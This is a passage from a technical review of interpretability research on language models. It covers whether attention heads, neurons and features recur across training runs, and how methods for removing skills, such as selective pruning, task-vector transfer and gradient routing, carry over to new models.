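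In nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and performance shifted sharply at similar checkpoints. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. The layer is therefore not arbitrary, because if it were random, all nine seeds would fall in the same two of six layers less than once in a thousand trials.

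But these may largely be the heads that Trott had found. In the test sentences, the deciding word always comes right before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would score highly. Rivière and Trott checked this in the main 14M model with phrases that separate the two words, like "friendly sort of lamb". One of the model's two best heads still attended to "friendly", but the one with the highest original score now attended mainly to "of". They did not check the other seeds.

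They also ablated the heads in the two main models by zeroing the weights that determine where the heads attend. In the 14M model, ablating the two best heads, singly or together, reduced the model's performance by about 21 percentage points more than ablating other heads in the same layer. The 410M model has 384 heads instead of 24, and some of its best heads attended to the deciding word whatever its position or part of speech. Yet ablating six of them had an effect about 30 times smaller, which disappeared by the last layers. Other heads can probably do the same work. A larger model may thus have heads that perform a role more clearly but depend less on them.

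### The same roles in four seeds of a small model

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four seeds of a tiny transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. For each head, the researchers estimated whether small changes to its weights that harm the model's predictions overall also make a particular token less likely. If they do, the head probably helps predict that token. This gives each token in its context 16 numbers, one per head. The researchers then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together.

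The four maps looked much alike. Word endings, digits and repeated sequences occupied corresponding regions. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate cluster in every seed, although it developed differently in two. The researchers judged the similarity mostly by eye. In the seed they studied most closely, 95% of the variation lay along one direction, which follows a token's average over all heads. The maps could therefore look alike mainly because the same tokens affect all the heads similarly, rather than because the heads specialize similarly.

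Renumbering the heads would not change such a map, because it leaves the distances between tokens as they were. Wang, Baker and colleagues also list the heads that earlier work had identified in these models. The digit before the colon is the layer and the digit after it is the head, both counted from zero:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
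| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every seed has all three roles, but a head's number is almost no help in predicting its role. We also can't pair the heads one to one across seeds, because two seeds have twice as many previous-token and induction heads as the others. The match in layers across seeds is weak evidence of convergence. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so in a two-layer model the previous-token heads must be in the first layer and the induction heads in the second.

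### A circuit that keeps its algorithm while its heads change

Heads can also exchange roles within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was indirect object identification, the task in which John gives Mary a drink and the model has to supply her name. John's name appears twice in the prompt and Mary's only once. The circuit has three steps:

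| Step | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| 2 | S-inhibition heads | Use this to steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| 3 | Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| 3 | Copy-suppression heads | Lower the probability of "John", the repeated name |

In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model still gave "Mary" the higher probability because other heads copied the name instead. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". The main successor head was in layer 5 until late in training, when a head in layer 11 took over, so a role can move between layers even when the seed stays the same.

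To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step the expected heads account for. Suppose ablating every head that could directly influence the answer reduces Mary's lead over John by 4 points, and ablating only the name-mover and copy-suppression heads reduces it by 3. Those heads then account for 75% of the final step. In the real models, the expected heads accounted for more than 70% of this step and generally more than 50% of the earlier ones. These percentages stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

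At each checkpoint, the researchers selected whichever heads passed a test for each role, so one head could replace another without affecting the result. This does not make the result circular, because the percentages would have fallen if the model had switched to another method. But the percentages do not rule out other mechanisms, especially in the earlier steps, and those mechanisms may have changed.

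Tigges and colleagues also searched for circuits automatically at each checkpoint, and the components they found changed less over time in larger models. Some of the change probably comes from the search itself. They used only 70 prompts for the task with names, and Méloux and colleagues later found that resampling the prompts can considerably change the circuit found in a fixed model.

The algorithm was also similar across sizes, although Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads. Larger models used more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Each correlation was calculated from about six models, so it has to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance. Only the correlation for the task of completing a span of years did. Larger models also have more heads and MLP blocks, so their circuits may not make up a larger share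 of the model.

These models are all from the Pythia family, and the algorithm is less consistent across families. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia models choose the right name, but in the original GPT-2 circuit they lowered the probability of the correct answer. This fits Sun and Toneva's later finding that the GPT-2 and Pythia families share little of their method for this task.

### Transformers and Mamba

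*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) made a larger change by comparing Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and training text.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the most similar activations over a million tokens. They repeated this with a Pythia model from another seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model:

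| Compared with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders on another Pythia seed | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining only the autoencoders accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect match. Changing the seed as well lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. The matched features tend to lie at similar relative depths, with layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

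The comparison slightly favours Mamba, though. Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features, which raises the best match expected by chance. The criterion is also looser than Paulo and Belrose's one-to-one matching, because several Pythia features can match the same Mamba feature.

The best-matched pairs of features, with correlations near 1, typically respond to a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark. A shared tokenizer is an obvious explanation for these matches. Features for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features may respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. A skill like arithmetic probably depends on both simple and complex features, so the average correlation of 0.74 may overstate how well arithmetic features match.

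Wang, Ge and colleagues also found circuits in Mamba that work much like a transformer's induction heads, except that Mamba often stores information about a token when it processes the next one. The same role can evidently exist in a model without attention heads.

### Groups of neurons

Neurons can also form groups with a common role. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied such groups in two encoder–decoder models, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its MLP layers consist of 16 smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to one of them. T5 has ordinary MLP layers. After training, the researchers sorted the neurons in each of these layers into 16 groups, using correlations among them, and treated the groups as experts. The sorting does not change what T5 computes.

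They then gave every neuron 576 small tests. Of these, 529 required telling two meanings of a word apart, 39 concerned facts, and 8 came from standard classification tasks. A neuron scored well on a test if its highest activation in a text separated the two possible answers. For each test, the researchers marked the top 1% of neurons in a layer, and they called an expert functional if it contained many more marked neurons than chance would predict:

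| Grouping | Functional for word senses | Functional for facts | Functional for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, sorted neurons | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| T5, random groups | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35% | 26% | 22% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |

Random groups of neurons often pass the word-sense tests because the same neurons do well on many of them, while the chance calculation treats the tests as independent. The sorted groups improve on random groups much more for facts and tasks than for word senses.

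Zhang and colleagues tested whether the experts matter by dividing T5's layers more finely, into 96 experts each, and adding random noise to the activations of the experts that best predicted the answers on four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the experts in the last four layers, or about 3% of those in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing. Once the share of disturbed neurons exceeded 6%, disturbing whole experts reduced performance more than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons.

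However, accuracy also fell on five tasks not used to choose the experts. The experts therefore seem to support classification in general, and disabling them would not remove only one skill. The effect was much smaller in Switch Transformer, which the researchers fine-tuned after limiting which experts it could use. It averaged 74.5 on seven tasks with only the functional experts and 72.8 with only the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model.

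Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and, at each saved checkpoint, ranked the neurons and the experts separately by their scores on each test. The correlation between rankings at successive checkpoints reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for neurons. They conclude that a transformer first builds modules and then settles the roles of individual neurons.

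An expert's score is the average of its neurons' scores, however, and averaging can make rankings steadier. Suppose that each neuron's score has a lasting part and a part that changes independently from checkpoint to checkpoint, with $v$ times as much variance. If neurons in the same group of $m$ have a fraction $c$ of the lasting variance in common, the correlation between group averages at two checkpoints is

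$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{c + (1-c)/m}{c + (1-c)/m + v/m}$$

With $v = 1$, single neurons have a correlation of 0.5, and so do random groups ($c = 0$), because averaging shrinks both parts equally. But groups of 200 neurons reach 0.92 when their neurons share only 5% of the lasting variance. Zhang and colleagues found that real experts stabilized earlier than random groups, so the grouping reflects something in the model. But this could be a slight tendency for neurons in an expert to be good at the same things, which averaging makes visible long before the individual rankings settle.

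This experiment compares checkpoints from only one run of each model, and an expert's role could settle early in every run yet differ between runs. Mixture-of-experts models would be convenient for testing consistency across runs because their experts have fixed boundaries. Researchers could train Switch Transformer from several seeds, give every expert the same 576 tests, and find the one-to-one pairing of experts between runs that makes their scores most similar. Pairing random groups of neurons in the same way would provide a baseline.

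### Larger units or a looser test?

The studies of heads and neurons count different things. Gurnee et al. looked for a counterpart to every neuron in a model, while Trott and Tigges et al. started from a few roles already known to be common and checked whether some head performed them. Neurons also look fairly consistent when the test is whether some neuron fills a known role, since GPT2-medium has universal neurons for most letters of the alphabet. Heads look less consistent when every head needs a counterpart, since even the four tiny transformers have different numbers of heads in the same role.

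Two of these studies made a fair comparison by applying one measure to both kinds of unit. Wang, Ge and colleagues found almost no correlation between Pythia's neurons and their nearest equivalents in Mamba, while features reached 0.74. Zhang and colleagues found that experts stabilized earlier than neurons, as measured by the same rank correlation. So some of the gain in consistency probably comes from the units rather than the measure. But features are directions that an autoencoder learns, and are not necessarily larger than neurons in any useful sense. The experts' advantage comes partly from averaging and does not concern separate models.

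The evidence so far supports consistency in the roles of attention heads and, within Pythia, in their timing, but it doesn't show that most heads have counterparts. Researchers could test this by applying the neuron-matching procedure to every head in the Pythia seeds. They would correlate each head's attention weights with those of every head in another seed, over the same pairs of tokens, and subtract the correlation that arises merely because all heads attend heavily to nearby tokens or to the start of the text.

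## What removal methods must redo for each new model

Suppose that researchers have removed a model's ability to write code by disabling some of its neurons, and the developer then releases a new model. The researchers would like to reuse their earlier work. Their list of neurons is the part least likely to help, because separate training runs put the same role in different places. But the list is only one product of a longer procedure, and other parts of it can carry over:

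| Step | What carries over | What researchers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Collect examples of the skill and of abilities to keep | The prompts | Check that the new model has the skill and can handle the format |
| Score the units | The formula, and perhaps a rough idea of depth | The scores and the list of units |
| Choose a cutoff | A starting guess | The cutoff |
| Disable the units | Often the type of edit | Check that this edit works |
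| Test the other skills | The tests | All the results |
| Test whether the model relearns the skill | The training examples | All the results |

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried one such procedure, selective pruning, in several model families. It needs a "forget" dataset that represents the skill and a "retain" dataset that represents everything else. To remove coding, they used code from GitHub as the first and the Pile, with most of its code filtered out, as the second. They measured a neuron's importance to a dataset $D$ by the average size of its activation $z$:

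$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}|z_n(d)|$$

The neuron's score compares its importance to the two datasets:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose neuron A averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text, while neuron B averages 2.0 and 1.6. Neuron B is more active on code, but its score is only about 1.25, compared with 6 for neuron A, so the method removes A first.

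Pochinkov and Schoots set the weights of the top 2% of MLP neurons to zero, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left. They recalculated because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of the parts that researchers remove. At each step they measured how accurately the model predicted the next token of code and of other text. The table gives the largest difference between the two drops in accuracy, in percent:

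| Model | Removing MLP neurons | Removing units inside attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

The same removal method worked in all four model families, but not equally well, and the best kind of unit to remove also varied. In OPT, removing MLP neurons was about twice as selective as removing attention units, while in Pythia the two were equally selective. Pythia is the only one of the four trained without dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, so Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialized. This is only a guess, because the families also differ in training text and other respects.

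Neuron removal has no natural stopping point. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, accuracy on code fell by about 35% when accuracy on other text fell by 5%, and by about 80% when it fell by 20%. This trade-off differs between models, so someone has to decide how much damage to accept for each one.

### The same recipe in newer models

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) applied selective pruning to Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The pruning removed mathematics while keeping coding. When it was used to remove coding and keep mathematics, the output became nonsense after the removal of only 0.01% of neurons, about 46 in Llama-3-8b.

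Li and colleagues attribute their result to neurons that coding and mathematics share. The result doesn't necessarily mean newer models are harder to prune, because Pochinkov and Schoots tried to preserve performance on general text, not mathematics. Another possible explanation is that a few of the 46 neurons are needed to produce any text. If so, excluding units that every task needs, as Onami and colleagues did, might make selective pruning work here.

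Li and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, Neuron Adjust, leaves neurons in place but changes their inputs while the model runs. If a neuron's input looks more typical of the forget dataset than of the retain dataset, the method usually shifts it towards the retain dataset's typical range.

The other method, Key Space Detection, does not alter any neurons. It records the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each neuron in an MLP layer on examples of the skill. If every neuron in the layer then falls within

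$$\mu_i \pm \alpha\,\sigma_i$$

on a new question, the method stops the model and prints an error message. In the last layer of Llama-3-8b, a range of $\alpha = 15$ covered nearly all mathematics questions, and coding questions began to fall inside it above $\alpha = 20$. A different model or pair of skills would need a new value, and Li and colleagues have found no efficient automatic way to choose it.

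For most skills, Key Space Detection lowered performance on the target skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10% in the best of three runs. But it blocks the skill without removing it, so anyone who can modify the model could delete the check.

### Copying the list

GPT2-medium shows why copying a list of neurons fails. It has 98,304 MLP neurons, so a list of the top 0.1% contains 98. If a retrained copy also has 98 neurons for the skill, in unrelated positions, the expected overlap between the two lists is

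$$\frac{98 \times 98}{98{,}304} \approx 0.1$$

Nine times out of ten, the lists will have no neurons in common. In those cases, disabling the neurons on the copied list would be no better than disabling 98 random neurons.

Researchers could instead look for neurons in the second model that behave like the original 98. About 1.3% of neurons have counterparts across seeds, so matching would recover roughly one of the 98 if skill neurons are typical, which no one appears to have tested. Even if skill neurons were ten times as likely to have counterparts, matching would miss more than 80 of them, and those it found might not have the same effect in the second model. Matching is also more work than searching again. Gurnee and colleagues ran their GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens to match neurons, whereas a search for one skill may need only a few thousand prompts.

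Depth is a better guide than an index, but not a very precise one. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* applies one pruning recipe to four families, removing whole layers (which it calls blocks) that change the residual stream least. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) lists these choices:

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 12, 13 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 8, 13 |
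| SmolLM2-1.7B | 24 | 6, 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 13–16, 24–26 |

Every model loses at least one block 80% to 90% of the way through the network, but three also lose blocks much earlier. One of the two blocks removed from Llama is also removed from OLMo, which has the same number of blocks. The removed blocks are the least important overall, and the blocks that matter for a particular skill could vary more or less than these do across models.

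A removal method can have similar effects in several models even when it selects different units in each. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes a method that removes attention heads a model does not need for a chosen task. The selected heads differed between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and within each model they depended on the task, but in every case removing them reduced how much memorized training text the model reproduced. Removing random heads also reduced memorization but harmed performance much more, lowering GPT-2 XL's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%.

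### Models that descend from the same base

A list of skill-specific units is more likely to remain valid when the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so each neuron keeps its position and may keep much of its role. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) uses the weights of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B to find the token most closely associated with it. This token was the same before and after instruction tuning for 75.4% of neurons. Since Llama has more than 100,000 tokens, almost none of this agreement would arise by chance. One of these neurons is associated with "dog", and setting its activation to a very high value made the instruction-tuned model always choose dogs as its favourite animal.

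Lists of the most important neurons for a task change much more. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that base and instruction-tuned models shared only 24 to 58 of their top 200 neurons (12% to 29%) for recalling capital cities and for verb agreement, compared with less than one expected by chance. The top neurons stayed in similar layers. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports that the neurons specific to a type of instruction, such as coding or summarizing, changed considerably after fine-tuning, but that in mixture-of-experts models the same instructions still activated largely the same experts.

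A neuron can keep its associated token and still drop off a list, because a small change in its score may push it below the cutoff. Some of the changes in the list may also come from instability in the search. The old list is therefore a reasonable set of candidates for a model derived from the original, but researchers should rescore the neurons and repeat the ablation.

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* retrained an adapter while keeping the base model fixed. The original neurons switched the retrained adapter between memorized and worked-out answers in 55% to 77% of cases, depending on the task and the direction of the switch.

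### Moving neurons between sibling models

In *NEX*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) moved neurons directly between sibling models in the Qwen3-VL family, which processes both images and text. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which tends to answer right away, and a Thinking version, which reasons at length first.

To choose the neurons, they divided the Thinking model's reasoning into stretches of 32 tokens and counted how many MLP neurons became active for the first time in each. They treated periods with many new neurons as exploration, and periods with few as working through ideas that the model had already raised. A neuron that first became active during exploration gained credit if the neurons introduced with it were unusually active in the next working-out period. Otherwise it gained a penalty. If $m^+$ is its total credit and $m^-$ its total penalty, its weight is

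$$w = \tanh\!\left(\log\frac{m^+ + \epsilon}{m^- + \epsilon}\right)$$

This is 0 when credit and penalty are equal, and about 0.8 when there is three times as much credit. Chen, Feng and colleagues called neurons with positive weights effective and those with negative weights redundant. They then replaced the weights of one group at a time in the Instruct model with the Thinking model's weights, and measured the average change in accuracy on reasoning tasks:

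| Neurons transplanted | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | +7.77 points | +1.99 points |
| Redundant | −0.13 points | −0.69 points |

Sibling models can exchange weights more easily than the Llama 2 models of different sizes that Tan and colleagues used, because siblings' residual streams still use largely the same directions. The transplant suggests that neuron positions also still correspond between siblings, though copying the same neurons into shuffled positions would test this more directly.

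Some of the gain may come from making the Instruct model more like the Thinking model in general, since blends of the two versions can outperform both, though that would not explain why the redundant neurons failed to help. The gain was also much smaller in the larger model, and Chen, Feng and colleagues caution that the scores are most meaningful within one series of models. Because the experiment adds an ability, it doesn't show that disabling the same neurons would remove it.

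### Transferring the edit instead of the units

Another option is to transfer the change in the weights. If fine-tuning for a task changes a model's weights from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_A^{\text{ft}}$, the difference

$$\tau = \theta_A^{\text{ft}} - \theta_A$$

is called a task vector. Researchers can add it to a related model to improve performance on the task or subtract it to reduce performance. As *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) explains, this usually requires models that start from the same weights.

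Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, adapted task vectors to models with the same architecture but different pretraining. They reorder the old model's MLP neurons so that their weights resemble the new model's as closely as possible. For attention, they first pair whole heads, comparing them by properties of their weight matrices that do not depend on the order of rows or columns. They then reorder the coordinates within each pair of heads. If $\pi$ is the complete reordering and $\theta_B$ the new model's weights, the edited model is

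$$\theta_B + \pi(\tau)$$

The method needs no further training or examples of the task, and it transferred fine-tuned abilities in both image and text models. The reordering pairs every neuron with another, even when the match is poor, and an edit may still work when many matches are imperfect, so these transfers do not show that most neurons have close counterparts.

*Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) aligns two models with a rotation instead of a reordering, and finds the rotation from a few labelled examples. In its best cases, the transferred edit nearly matched fine-tuning the whole target model on a few examples. Neither reordering nor rotation suits models of different widths, because their neurons cannot all be matched one to one. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) therefore tries to reproduce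 the edit's effect on the model's representations.

The experiments described so far mostly add abilities. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports removing them from image models with edits made for other models, including models from other families. The results below are averages over 240 combinations. The last two columns show the damage to two general image benchmarks:

| Strength of the edit | Points lost on the target task | Points lost on CIFAR-100 | Points lost on ImageNet |
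|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Full | 35.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

An edit made for the same model removed as much of the target task with about half as much damage elsewhere. Stronger edits soon stopped being selective. When erasure was nearly complete, the last eight points of forgetting lowered the score on a control benchmark by 25 points.

This is the clearest sign that a removal can transfer across model families, and it does not depend on finding matching neurons. But it comes from image tasks, where success means that the model misclassifies pictures. The approach may not work as well for a skill like programming, which involves long sequences of decisions.

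### Searching again for the source of repetition loops

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated a search in several models to fix repetition loops. When asked for a long list, such as all 88 constellations, Gemma 4 models sometimes repeat one answer until they run out of space. The steps for removing a loop are much the same as those for removing a skill.

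The researchers recorded a looping answer from each model and disabled the attention or MLP part of each layer in turn to find where this most changed the probability of the repeated token. They then scored neurons in promising layers with a gradient-based estimate and tested several edits on complete answers. In the 26-billion-parameter model, a mixture of experts, they searched for experts instead of neurons.

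The selected edits were quite different. The researchers tested them on new random seeds and six new prompts, four of which were paraphrases of the originals. They also made five random edits to each model, with the same number of units and the same layers:

| Gemma 4 model | Selected edit | Loops in 96 answers, before and after | Better than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron and amplify another | 6, 1 | Only with reasoning mode off |
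| E4B | Zero 3 neurons | 18, 2 | Yes |
| 26B | Switch off 3 experts | 9, 6 | No |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons | 13, 3 | Only with reasoning mode on |

In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The prompts, the loop detector and the general approach carried over between models, but the layers, the number of units and often the type of edit did not.

The neuron rankings were unstable even within one model. When Lazaridis and colleagues analyzed several looping answers to the same prompt, the lists of the 100 highest-scoring neurons overlapped by about 10% on average in E4B and 20% in 31B. They therefore used the scores only to suggest candidates and judged each edit by its effect on complete answers.

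A simpler edit to E2B shows why this judgement needs fresh prompts. Reversing one neuron eliminated all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose that neuron. On new prompts, it fixed five loops but caused three others, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. The two-neuron edit did better, but the model's lists then covered 70% of the correct items instead of 80%.

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested other model families. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of looping answers from 74 to 42 out of 400. In LFM2.5-1.2B, a 100-neuron edit reduced it from 4 to 1 out of 9, but one of five random edits reduced it just as much. The approach has had some success in three families, although the evidence from LFM2.5 is very weak.

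### Testing retained skills and relearning

Tests can often be reused unchanged, but a good result in one model is weak evidence about the next. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests whether knowledge removed in one language remains accessible in others, using 174 languages and three model families. It also tests reworded questions. Rewordings with modal verbs, such as "could" or "might", were the biggest weakness in all three families, but the order of the other weaknesses varied. A tester could therefore try modal verbs first on a fourth family, but would still have to run the test to find out whether they reveal a problem.

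A model that fails these tests of the skill may still relearn it quickly. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning the edited model on a few examples and measuring how much training it needs to recover the skill. Pochinkov and Schoots considered this test valuable but did not run it because of the cost.

A model can probably recover some of a removed skill through fine-tuning. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) removed neurons from models specialized in mathematics and programming, and found that fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance, particularly after heavy pruning. They were trying to compress the models, so they removed the neurons that seemed least important for the skill. Recovery could be slower after removing the most important ones.

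But those neurons may have many substitutes. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) divides the 352,256 MLP neurons of Llama2-7B into groups of 64, ranked by how well they indicate the answers to language tasks. Accuracy declined only gradually from the best groups to the worst, and even the worst beat a random baseline. Fine-tuning might therefore teach the model to rely on neurons that the original search ignored. The information is present in these groups, but the model might not be able to use it equally well, so each removal still needs its own test of relearning.

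### The cost of a new search

Finding the units usually takes little compute. Li and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes to set up their methods for Llama-3-8b on one older data-centre GPU, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

Testing an edit can take much more computing. In the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, disabling each part of 30 layers takes 60 passes over one recorded answer, or about 92,000 tokens for an answer of the maximum length, 1,536 tokens. Testing one candidate edit on the original prompts takes 128 answers, or up to 197,000 tokens. The final comparison of the original model, the selected edit and five random edits takes 672 answers, or up to about a million tokens. The researchers also ran several general benchmarks.

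A rough calculation can include relearning. A model needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to process a token, where $P$ is its number of parameters, and about $6P$ to train on one. The amounts of text below are invented but plausible:

| Work | Tokens | Cost relative to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Score all neurons on 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens | 0.2 million | 1 |
| Try 10 cutoffs on 1,000 questions with 300-token answers | 3 million | 15 |
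| Compare the original, the selected edit and five random edits on 5,000 such questions | 10.5 million | 53 |
| Try to restore the skill in five training runs of 1 million tokens | 5 million | 75 |

In this example, scoring the neurons takes less than 1% of the computing. Gradient-based scores or a more extensive search would raise that share, but even a list of neurons that transferred perfectly to the new model would save little if the developer repeated every test. The calculation leaves out the time needed to write good prompts and investigate failures.

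### Could automatic searches make recurrence unimportant?

If a search takes this little effort, developers could run it on every new model, whether or not the same neurons recur. Similar patterns of specialization recur across model families, which gives developers some reason to expect that a search will find separable units. Repeating the search for each model may be good enough for low-stakes uses, such as reducing repetition.

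The argument is weaker for a dangerous skill, because searches can fail, as they did for coding in Li and colleagues' test of selective pruning and for physical common sense in GPT-OSS. An automatic system would need the resource-intensive tests to detect such failures. It would also need data that represents the skill well, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data may not exist, as do Pochinkov and Schoots.

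Recurrence would also make earlier evidence more useful. If a neuron had the same role in ten models, experiments on it would tell us something specific about its counterpart in an eleventh. If only the recipe carries over, we mainly know how often it has worked. With nine successes in ten models, and no other information, a standard estimate of the chance of success in the next is

$$\frac{9 + 1}{10 + 2} \approx 83\%$$

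This leaves a one-in-six chance of failure, even if the new model resembles the earlier ones. A developer might accept that risk for an edit that fixes repetitive lists, but not for one meant to remove a dangerous ability. Gradient routing, which assigns a skill to chosen units before training, could make the search unnecessary, but the developer would still need to test the result.

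## Choosing a skill's location before training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose where a skill will be located instead of searching for it afterwards. The random seed normally determines which neurons take on which role. But if the developer lets examples of that skill update only certain neurons during training, they know in advance which neurons to disable, whatever the seed.

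### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change almost every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead choose which parts of the network each piece of text can change. Suppose that a layer produces activations $\mathbf{a}$, and let $\mathbf{m}$ be a mask of ones and zeros that depends on the current token. The layer then passes on

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{a} + (1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathrm{stop}(\mathbf{a})$$

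where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\mathrm{stop}$ leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to $\mathbf{a}$, so the mask does not affect the prediction. It only prevents the layer from learning through the coordinates where the mask is zero.

While training a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to the first residual-stream dimension in layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once the chosen units help to predict related text, the remaining error is smaller, so training does less to make other units learn the same thing.

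They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. For 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", they routed gradients to the first 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training they deleted those neurons, trained the damaged model on general text for 32 steps, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two biology texts. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the deletion:

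| Test text | Right after deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The second row suggests that the model lost more than the 20 words themselves. But the deletion at first harmed performance on general text more than on biology, and biology became the worse affected only after retraining. Some of this difference may arise because the retraining used more general text than biology. Deleting 80 unrouted neurons per layer and repeating the same retraining would show how much.

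### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports two weaknesses in the original method. Blocking an activation's gradient also changes what earlier layers learn, which disrupts training, and it leaves a masked neuron's output weights free to change. The paper's variant, selective gradient masking, lets gradients flow normally and then discards the ones for parameters that should not change.

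They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the skill they want to remove. The weights into and out of these units are the forget parameters, and nearly all the others are the retain parameters. What happens in training depends on the label of the text:

| Label | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Normal | Set the retain parameters' gradients to zero | Forget only |
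| Retain | Set the forget parameters to zero | Normal | Retain only |
| None | Normal | Normal | Both |

After training, they permanently set the forget parameters to zero. The forward mask prepares the model for this by training it to predict ordinary text without those parameters.

A model with four parameters shows one update. It has a retain neuron and a forget neuron, each with an input weight $u$ and an output weight $v$:

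$$\hat{y} = v_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_r x) + v_f\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_f x), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$$

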